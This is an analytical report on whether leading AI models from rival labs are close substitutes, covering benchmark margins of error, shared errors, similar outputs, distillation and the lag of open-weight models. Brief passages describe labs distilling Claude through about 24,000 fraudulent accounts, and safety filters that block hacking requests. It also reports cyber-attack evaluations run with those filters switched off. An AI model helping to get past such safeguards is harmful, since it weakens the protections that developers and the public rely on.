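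Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. Three points is therefore about a seventh of the distance between those two models, which is small compared with a generation of progress but larger than the overall gap between Astra and Fable. Points are also an imprecise measure of ability. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130. We can use the points to tell which system is ahead in software, but not how much more software it can write.

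Another index, the Intelligence Index, ranked the same two models in the opposite order. It combines the results of tests that the company Artificial Analysis runs itself. Artificial Analysis's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a score of 61 for Astra on 3 September, five points below Fable 5.1. The company then replaced many of the tests, and in the October version Astra was second and Fable 5.1 was not in the top three. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that an overall score depends on the choice and weighting of tasks, and when models are this close, those decisions can affect the ranking more than the differences between the models do.

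The October version allows a fairer comparison, because one evaluator ran all the tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, 58 points and GPT-6 Astra 57. Here are their scores on four of the nine tests, with one of the four split into its two halves:

| Test | Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gap, in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software changes (FrontierCode 2.0) | 132 | 46% | 42% | about 5 |
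| Scientific workflows (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 70 | 59% | 63% | about 3 |
| Hard reasoning questions (half of HLE-Diamond) | 500 | 78% | 78% | 0 |
| Hard knowledge questions (other half) | 500 | 58% | 50% | 40 |
| Research physics (CritPt v2, hard questions) | 40 | 61% | 72% | 4 or 5 |

These look like two distinct profiles, with Opus better at software and knowledge and Astra better at science. But the tests are short, and a different choice of questions could have given different results. If a model scores p on n questions, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). On the physics test this is about 7 points for each model, which makes about 10 for the gap between them, so a gap of 11 could easily be luck. The gaps in software and scientific workflows are each smaller than their standard errors of 6 and 8 points. Only the knowledge gap, 8 points with a standard error of about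 3, is clearly more than chance. The formula ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions, so the true margins are probably somewhat smaller. (Astra's physics score is also from its "high" setting, while the other scores are from "max".)

Artificial Analysis points out that no model leads on all nine tests: Opus 5.5 leads three, Astra two, and four other models one each. This is weak evidence of specialization, because chance alone would spread the first places among several models that were equally good at everything. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are stronger evidence. The Chinese model scored 46 overall, 12 points below the leader, yet came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%.

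A gap that recurs across several analyses is better evidence of a real difference than any single gap, because luck shouldn't keep favouring the same lab in the same subject. The best-supported difference in profile between two leading labs is Anthropic's lean towards software. Its models were relatively strong at software in Epoch AI's analysis of components, in the prediction errors of Ho and colleagues and in Lee's breakdown, and Opus 5.5 came first on FrontierCode. These four results cover models from 2024 to 2026, though three of them rely on Epoch AI's data.

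In November 2026 both labs released new models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which implies a score of about 62. OpenAI's model again led on scientific workflows, and Anthropic's again led on HLE-Diamond. But Anthropic's model also led in physics, where GPT-6 Astra had beaten Opus 5.5 in October. The October lead is poor evidence of a lasting specialization, because it was within the margin of error and reversed with the next models.

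GPT-6.2 Astra is also behind in software on a harder test of professional work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. Astra came first overall with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, a gap of about six tasks, but the paper describes Astra as bad at software engineering.

Most of Astra's 2.9-point lead may come from one field, alignment, which tests whether a model behaves as it should. Thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes alignment scores of 37.6% for Astra and 9.3% for Fable. Much of Astra's gain there came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which it asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. If all 11 fields count equally, this 28-point difference contributes 2.6 points to the total. It might matter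 much more to an insurer than to a chip designer.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

Models with equal scores may fail different questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and each of two models fails 200. If they fail the same 200, neither model answers a question that the other misses. If their failures are independent, they share only about 40, and each model succeeds on about 160 questions where the other fails. A firm that could send each question to the better model would gain nothing in the first case, but in the second it would cut failures from 200 to about 40.

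Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' mistakes directly. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. They ignored correct answers because two good models will agree on most of those.

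When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer much more often than they would have by guessing. On the Helm questions, which have three wrong options each, random guesses would match 33% of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random guesses would match 13% of the time, and the average pair agreed 42% of the time. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of their shared errors, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

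More accurate models agreed with each other more often. In the Helm data, the fitted formula gives 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. If agreement kept rising with accuracy up to the human level, the best systems would resemble each other more than today's do, whichever labs made them.

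Two things could exaggerate the trend. Some wrong options in a good multiple-choice question are more tempting than others, and people also tend to pick the same one, so models' agreement on wrong answers can easily exceed what random guessing would produce. Benchmarks also contain questions whose official answers are wrong. A very accurate model makes few real mistakes, so a larger share of its apparent errors will be correct answers that the benchmark marks as wrong. Other accurate models will give the same answers.

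But shared errors also appear in a task closer to real work. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then simulated firms that interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Applicants rejected by one model are likely to be rejected by the others, so a second model gives a firm less new information than it might expect.

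### Whether models give the same answers to open questions

Many requests, such as those for a slogan or a name, have no correct answer, so models could differ horizontally, as a matter of taste. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, and had more than 70 models answer 100 of them 50 times each. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. A similarity of 1 means two texts have the same embedding, and values near zero mean the texts are unrelated.

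Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of an iPhone case shared whole phrases. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the most common answer was that time is a river.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these figures lack a proper comparison. Two descriptions of an iPhone case will be similar even if their ideas differ, because they share a subject and format. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of about 0.1 for random pairs of answers to different requests, but only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that contained different ideas, and found a median similarity of 0.70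 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models.

This objection explains only part of the effect. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, but the original study's pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the request for a metaphor about time with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it makes models look more alike than they usually are. A change in the wording of the request also reliably made the answers more varied.

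Neither study compares the models with people, who might also give the same answer, that time is a river. Kim and colleagues cite a study that does make this comparison, and it found that language models' answers to creative tasks were much more similar to each other than people's answers were. Today's models seem to be close substitutes for someone buying slogans, at least if the buyer takes the first answer. Most of the evidence on shared mistakes and similar answers supports the commodity view, while the benchmark breakdowns point to modest but repeated differences in the models' strengths. These findings are compatible because labs can train on similar text and produce models with similar tendencies, yet put different amounts of work into software or science.

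### How measurements mislead

A test that has become too easy makes models look more alike. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, two models that are 0.2 units of capability apart score 50% and 69% on a test with α = 4 whose difficulty equals the weaker model's capability. If the test were one unit easier, they would score 98.2% and 99.2%. The gap in scores would shrink from 19 points to one, even though the gap in capability is the same.

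Evaluators therefore drop tests once they are saturated (the best models get nearly everything right). Artificial Analysis (2026) removed a well-known set of science questions, GPQA Diamond, from its index in September for this reason. Removing easy questions can also widen the measured gaps between models. The October index has 40 physics questions, cut from 70 by removing 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. If Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got those 30 right, they would score about 78% and 84% on the full set, a gap of 6 points rather than the 11 on the remaining 40. In the same update, the best open-weight model fell from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Harder questions may explain part of this, as may the greater use of private questions, which labs can't train on.

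The amount of computing a model uses for each answer matters even more. Labs let users choose an effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it replies. Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task. This 23-point difference is much larger than the differences between the leading labs. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2 also loses its lead over GPT-6.2 Astra when it runs one setting lower, where both score 62. The gap between two models can thus depend on the settings used, so a fair comparison has to fix either the setting or the cost.

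Developers' own comparisons often don't hold the effort setting or the set of tasks constant. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost. OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" setting and compared it with Fable at its maximum, where Fable is most expensive. Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in. The claim may be true, but the difference in cost partly reflects OpenAI's choice of settings.

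The software around the model can change the result as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Its organizers, ARC Prize, ran GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in two harnesses, a standard one and one adapted to the developer's own system. These are the scores that thezvi quotes:

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's adapter | Difference |
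|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% | 43.3 |
| Astra's lead | 15.4 | 1.8 | |

With the standard harness, Astra looks clearly better than Sol. With the adapter, the two are almost interchangeable on this test, partly because both scores are close to the 100% maximum, and Sol's run cost 64% less. A comparison of models should use the same harness for all of them. But a buyer gets the model and its harness together, so testing each model in its developer's harness is closer to what that buyer will experience.

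Refusals cause a similar problem. Kan and colleagues found that safety classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, lowered the scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in some fields. They think this is probably why Google's Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology. Leaving out the affected fields gives a better comparison of ability, but a biology company would still have reason to count refusals as failures, since it gets no help either way.

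Even careful tests can miss differences that users notice. The company Every tries new models on its own coding, writing and design work. In a report quoted by thezvi, it said that nobody on its team who tried GPT-6.2 Astra went back to it. They found that it was a step back for writing and stopped too soon on large coding projects. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model may get a low overall score on the ECI despite being very capable in its field.

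Better statistics can help show whether a two-point lead on the ECI reflects a real difference in benchmark performance, but not whether the benchmarks resemble a job. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change to the ECI that gives better-justified margins of error and lets users compare two models directly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how those two models and four others did on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the ECI, but none of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

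## How fast rivals copy a lead

Differences between the labs' models would matter little in a market for human-level systems if rivals could copy any advantage within weeks. Between 2024 and 2026, labs took from a few weeks to most of a year to match a leading model, depending on the skill and on how much computing power they had. Much of what makes the labs' models alike also helps lagging labs catch up.

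### Why labs build similar models

Labs pre-train their models on much the same public text. In the Contraptions essay that likens models to coal, gold and potatoes, Venkatesh Rao argues that most of the knowledge in that text is itself a commodity. A new idea starts with a few people who find it unsettling. A larger group then explores it, and eventually it becomes ordinary knowledge. Classical mechanics has reached that stage, although only a minority of people can understand it. Models also pick up fringe ideas, but most of what they learn is what people already agree on.

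Rao noticed the effect in a chatbot he built from his old writing and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The bot talked at length about subjects he knows nothing about and doesn't care about. To make it more like him, he had to add filters modelled on these gaps in his knowledge and interests.

Rao's argument works better for knowledge than for skills that models learn by practice. He calls some fields, including code and protein folding, "unexpectedly playable", meaning their rules are regular enough for a system to get much further than its data would suggest. In these fields, a model's ability also depends on how much practice its lab gives it, which can differ between labs.

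Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as models improve, their internal representations of the world become more alike, even if one learns from text and another from images, because the same world produced both. As evidence, they showed that better language models more closely matched image models in which items they represented as similar. But the match reached only about 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later found that bigger models get higher similarity scores partly for statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, models still matched on which items are close neighbours, but much of the broader convergence disappeared. Even models with similar representations could differ in skill, just as two doctors who have learned the same anatomy can differ in their ability to operate.

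Hardware is a weaker reason for AI systems to be alike. AI chips are all good at multiplying large tables of numbers, so labs favour model designs that mostly do this. But the chips differ. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Google controls more AI computing power than anyone else, largely through chips of its own design.

Methods spread through publications, gossip and researchers who change employer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples of how fast this can happen. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, several other labs followed within months. Even without the details, a lab that knows a method works can put its effort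 into reproducing it.

Published papers and researchers who change labs make models more alike, but they don't especially favour the labs that are behind. Leading labs read the papers of smaller ones such as DeepSeek, and researchers move in both directions.

### Distillation

Distillation is the most direct way to copy a rival. A lab sends a stronger model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. It needs no access to the stronger model's parameters and little data by the standards of pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025.

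DeepSeek-R1's own distilled versions show how much of a model's ability survives. The students were Qwen models of various sizes, made by Alibaba. Epoch AI gives their scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for schools, on MATH, a set of easier competition problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
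| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. On GPQA, where guessing would score 25%, it loses most of the teacher's advantage over guessing. Comparing the two on MATH alone would make the copy look much better than it is.

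American labs accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to Just Security. In July 2026, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The accusers have an interest in the matter. Labs also distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, and this practice is generally accepted.

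Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Claude Fable 5 came out. If Moonshot distilled Fable, the distillation could have affected little more than post-training in that time. This fits Zvi's judgement in *On Kimi K3* that the model is "somewhat distilled" and closer to the leaders in post-training than in pre-training.

Distillation probably can't close the whole gap between rich and poor labs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing, but not ten times less. The reduction in computing is much bigger for a lab that only wants a few narrow skills. A poor lab therefore has good reason to match the leaders on a few skills and neglect the rest, which would make its mix of strengths and weaknesses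 less like theirs.

### What keeps models different

To let their models practise chosen skills, labs build or buy training environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic check on the result. An environment for insurance work might contain a copy of an insurer's software, a thousand invented claims and a program that checks each settlement. A rival that distils the finished model, training its own model on the outputs, gets examples of good settlements but not the environment, so its model can't practise beyond those examples. Epoch AI therefore expects followers to need their own environments.

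Rivals should catch up fastest in skills whose training environments are cheap to build. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, expects open-weight models to stay close behind the leaders in coding, because public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works. By the same reasoning, a lead in handling difficult insurance claims should last longer, since a follower would first have to obtain the claims and find someone able to judge the settlements.

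Data from a lab's customers could also preserve a lead. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 forum post by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, suggests that the big closed labs learn from more business customers and pay relatively less attention to benchmark scores. If so, their advantage in real work would be larger than tests show. The post labels this as speculation, and it is hard to check because labs don't publish such data.

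Rivals have to repeat experiments when the leader doesn't publish its methods. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI. If copying were easy, they could skip the research and use nearly all their computing for the final run. Even a follower that knew exactly what to do would need perhaps three months to train its model, and the leader would keep improving during that time.

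Labs also make different choices about their models' manner and refusals. A rival may not want to copy these choices, so the differences can last as long as the labs want. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the open-weight model answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models did. It also never refused in ten tasks that involved writing code to exploit a security flaw.

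### How long leaders stay ahead

By Epoch AI's count, no model since GPT-4 has led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 100 days. GPT-4 led it for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 leading models up to June 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

But many of these leaders lost their place to another model from the same lab. In Epoch AI's scores, the models that took the lead after GPT-5 (August 2025) were GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. All but Gemini 3 Pro are OpenAI's, so the lead passed between labs in only two of those six changes. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error.

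The time a rival lab takes to reach the leader's score is more informative. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 in March 2026, and Anthropic passed that twelve weeks later with Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April, and Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of it less than seven weeks later. Neither case looks like copying. Seven weeks is too short to study a new model and train another from the start, so Anthropic must have been working on Fable 5 before GPT-5.5 Pro came out. The two labs stay close because they have similar methods and large budgets, and they would probably stay close for a while even if neither could see the other's products.

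### How far behind open-weight models are

Copying is more important for labs with smaller budgets, which include most makers of open-weight models. Estimates of how far these models lag behind the closed ones vary with the test:

| Test | Lag of leading open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
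| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The shortest estimate, four months, relies on a lenient test of whether an open-weight model has caught up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent leading model that wasn't significantly better. An open-weight model could count as level with a closed one that was probably better, as long as their margins of error overlapped enough. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore probably too optimistic for a buyer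 who wants to know when an open-weight model will be as good as today's best closed one.

The WeirdML team used a simpler method. For each of 17 benchmarks, they set thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time from when the first closed model passed each one to when the first open-weight model did. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 passed 4.3 months later. The lag was shortest around that time and has grown since.

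The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that makers of open-weight models train towards the public ones, either deliberately or by letting test questions into their training data. Server faults could also contribute, because testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers to keep private questions private, and faults on those servers can lower the scores. The kind of skill tested may matter as well as the secrecy, since all three private reasoning tests had long lags.

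*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that how far open-weight models lag closed ones also depends on the length of the task. On 70 narrow security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on the long attack it did worse than a model seven months older that hadn't been among the leaders. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In its tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

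### Whether followers copy the whole profile

A lag in general level is a poor guide to which skills a rival has copied. Suppose a leader scores 80 for contracts and 80 for software, and six months later a rival scores 95 and 65. Their averages are equal, so a chart of general level would show a lag of six months, but the rival is ahead in contracts and may be a year behind in software. The threshold method has a related weakness, since a score that no open-weight model has reached doesn't count towards the average lag, even if a closed model reached it long ago.

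CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how uneven catching up can be. Z.ai claimed that its model's ability at coding was roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI tested it on public benchmarks and on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
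| School mathematics competition (SMT 2025) | 97.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% |
| Public software test (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| Private software test (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| Exploiting security flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 on the science and mathematics tests, but both are nearly saturated. It is well behind on the other three tests. CAISI also found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6, contrary to Z.ai's claim.

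In the table, only the comparison with GPT-5.5 suggests that GLM-5.2 does especially badly on the private test. Because the public test is easier, it is fairer to compare odds, the share a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public software test and 5 times on the private one. Opus 4.8's odds are 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both. So Z.ai may have trained towards the public test, but GLM-5.2 is weaker than Opus at software generally.

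Kimi K3's results are even more uneven. It tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of text answers by users' votes, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it also came first in a similar ranking for building the visible part of websites, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5. On the usual scale for such rankings, that gap means users would prefer Kimi K3's work to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. But the same article reports that Kimi K3 scored only about 39% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, while some American models scored close to 90%.

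Kimi K3 was also far behind at breaking into computers. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the two institutes, tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never took full control, while the strongest American models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts but reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

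The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a lab that distilled Claude would get few examples of that skill. The institutes switched off such filters when they tested the American models, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have accessed. If so, a lab can slow rivals from copying a skill by blocking requests that would reveal it.

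The explanation is plausible but can't be complete, because Kimi K3 is also far behind Claude in mathematics, which no filter hides. Advanced mathematics and hacking both take long chains of reasoning in which one mistake can ruin the result, and a model may need a lot of its own practice to do that well. If so, distillation would copy a leading model's style and routine work faster than its hardest skills, whether or not the leader hid them. Firms that mostly need routine work might find the follower's model a good substitute, but a research laboratory would not.

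### Two old forecasts

In May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher, "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". The researcher argued that people working with open-weight models were quickly closing the gap with the big labs, and that they were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters.

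The memo was right that no lab could keep an ability to itself for long, but wrong to suggest that open-weight models would soon catch up. Meta's Llama 3 took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, and three years after the memo the best open-weight models were still months behind. The developers that kept up were companies such as Z.ai, which had a stock-market value of about $65 billion in July 2026, rather than hobbyists with $100.

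Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made nearly the opposite forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Labs had stopped publishing their best methods, so he expected their approaches to diverge over the following years, with some labs getting stuck while others raced ahead. He also expected it to become much harder for open-weight models to compete.

Two years later there was little sign of this among the leading labs, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were 0.3 points apart on Epoch AI's index in June 2026. OpenAI kept the details of its reasoning method secret, but other labs had working versions within months. Aschenbrenner's forecast has been more accurate for open-weight models. Their lag on the WeirdML team's benchmarks has grown since January 2025, though AISI's figures for cyber skills show it shrinking. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, which include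 most of the leading open-weight ones, have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Labs sometimes keep their most capable models private or release them only to selected customers, and Epoch AI notes that the true gap may be larger than its index shows as a result. A rival can't distil a model it has no access to, so if labs withheld their best systems more often, leads could last longer than they did between 2024 and 2026.

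## Whether learning on the job and AI-run research would make systems more alike

The models of 2024 to 2026 learned almost nothing lasting from their work after release, and people directed most of the research behind their successors. Human-level systems might change both. A system that kept improving from its own work after release (continual learning) could pick up skills that its rivals lack. If AI systems did the research that produces better AI systems (recursive self-improvement), rival labs might all arrive at equivalent designs, or the first lab to achieve this might get far ahead.

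### Systems that learn a job

A model's parameters normally stay fixed once the lab releases it, so a firm has to supply the same background with every request. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives an example from his own work in *We are near the end of the exponential*, his early 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He rates models perhaps seven out of ten at picking the best clips from a transcript, but he can't coach them to improve as he could an employee. So he still hires people, who spend months learning what he and his audience like.

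Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the lab Safe Superintelligence, thinks this ability to learn matters more than what a system knows at the start. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, because people have a foundation of skills and learn the rest as they go. He imagined a lab releasing something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old, who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Two labs could release equally good learners that became quite different workers after a few years.

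Sutskever predicted that competing labs would specialize in this way. After one company made an advance, others would produce something similar and prices would fall, as has happened with AI so far. But the companies would then settle into different niches, as species do. One company's system might be much better at some complicated area of business, and another's at litigation. A rival's system could learn litigation too, but the rival might not want to start from scratch against a company that had already put a huge amount of computing and experience into it.

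A second lab might not train its system for a field where another lab's system already excels. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system needs $1 billion of computing and practice to become excellent at litigation. A lab with no competitors in the field earns $300 million a year after running costs, or $1.5 billion over five years. If a second lab pays for the same training, competition lowers the price and each earns $80 million a year, or $400 million over five years. The second lab would lose $600 million, so it does better to train its system for another field. If the training cost only $100 million, both labs would enter, and buyers could choose between two similar systems for litigation.

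Specialization therefore depends on learning being expensive, which it may not be for systems that are exceptionally good at it. Patel guessed that people who join Sutskever's company are productive within six months. A system that learned as quickly, with thousands of copies practising at once, might master most fields for much less than $1 billion. Learning would stay expensive in fields where feedback is slow or rare, such as litigation, because a case can take years to decide.

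Patel raised a different objection, that labs would take different branches only if several of them had such a learner at about the same time. The first lab to get one could set copies of it to learn every job in the economy. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that it wouldn't happen. He didn't explain why. He also has a stake in the answer, because his company had raised $3 billion and had no product yet, and it would have little to sell if the first lab with a good learner took every job.

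Patel's own forecast weakens his objection. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) predicts that labs will probably release a first version of continual learning in 2026, but that a human-level version might take another five to ten years. Rivals who tried an early version would see how it worked and soon reproduce it. Several labs would then have similar continual learners at the same time, which Patel said specialization requires.

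### Pooling what the copies learn

Patel also expects copies of a model to merge what they have learned, which human specialists can't do. One copy would learn contract law while another learned to repair software, and the lab would combine their skills in a single model. He told Sutskever that such a model would in effect become superintelligent, even if no AI ever did AI research. Patel reports that the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested sending specialized agents out to work and having them bring what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which the lab would train on all of it in batches. Each agent would have a core of reasoning ability and the knowledge its job requires.

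In this scheme, each lab has many specialists of its own. An insurer choosing between two labs would compare two claims specialists, each backed by a model with experience of many other trades. The labs' systems would differ only to the extent that their copies had pooled different experience.

Patel expects extra experience to help less and less. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would be unlikely to see anything important that the others had missed. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the number of copies cuts mistakes by a fifth. If a lab with a million copies makes mistakes in 4% of tasks, a lab with 100,000 makes them in 5%, and a newcomer with 1,000 in about 8%. The two bigger labs would be fairly close substitutes, but the newcomer would be clearly worse. Pooling what copies learn would thus make systems alike in trades that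 several labs serve on a large scale, but not in trades that only one lab has entered.

Some people expect pooling to eliminate specialists. They argue that human specialists exist because people pass on skills slowly and nobody can practise law and medicine at the same moment. An AI that had mastered contract law could send the relevant parameters to another AI, like a file. Economists' models of trade between separate experts would then apply no better to AI than to the two halves of a brain. They also point out that general models have repeatedly overtaken systems built for a single profession, such as medical diagnosis.

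The argument is about copies that can share parameters, and rival labs have no reason to share theirs with each other. Each lab might therefore have its own universal system. Two such systems would be alike if each had learned nearly every skill that buyers want, but they could differ a great deal before then.

A lab also may not be able to merge skills so easily. Suppose a tiny model has two parameters, both set to 10. One copy learns contracts, which raises the first parameter to 12, and another learns software, which lowers the second to 7. A merged model with 12 and 7 has both skills. But if both skills depend on the first parameter, one copy sets it to 12 and the other to 7, and no single value suits both. Real models have billions of parameters, and each skill may involve many of them, so training a model on a new task can damage what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic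 forgetting.

Labs could get round this in other ways. In Millidge's scheme, the central model learns from the agents' work, so labs don't have to merge the agents' parameters, but the extra training takes computing power and the model still needs enough capacity for everything the agents learn. Copies could also send each other written notes. For many jobs these might be short, since the model would already have the profession's general skills and would mainly need to know who the customers and colleagues are and what they want. But a model has limited working memory, and new jobs, products and rules could appear as fast as labs expand that memory. A lab might then have a model that can learn any job but doesn't know all of them at once.

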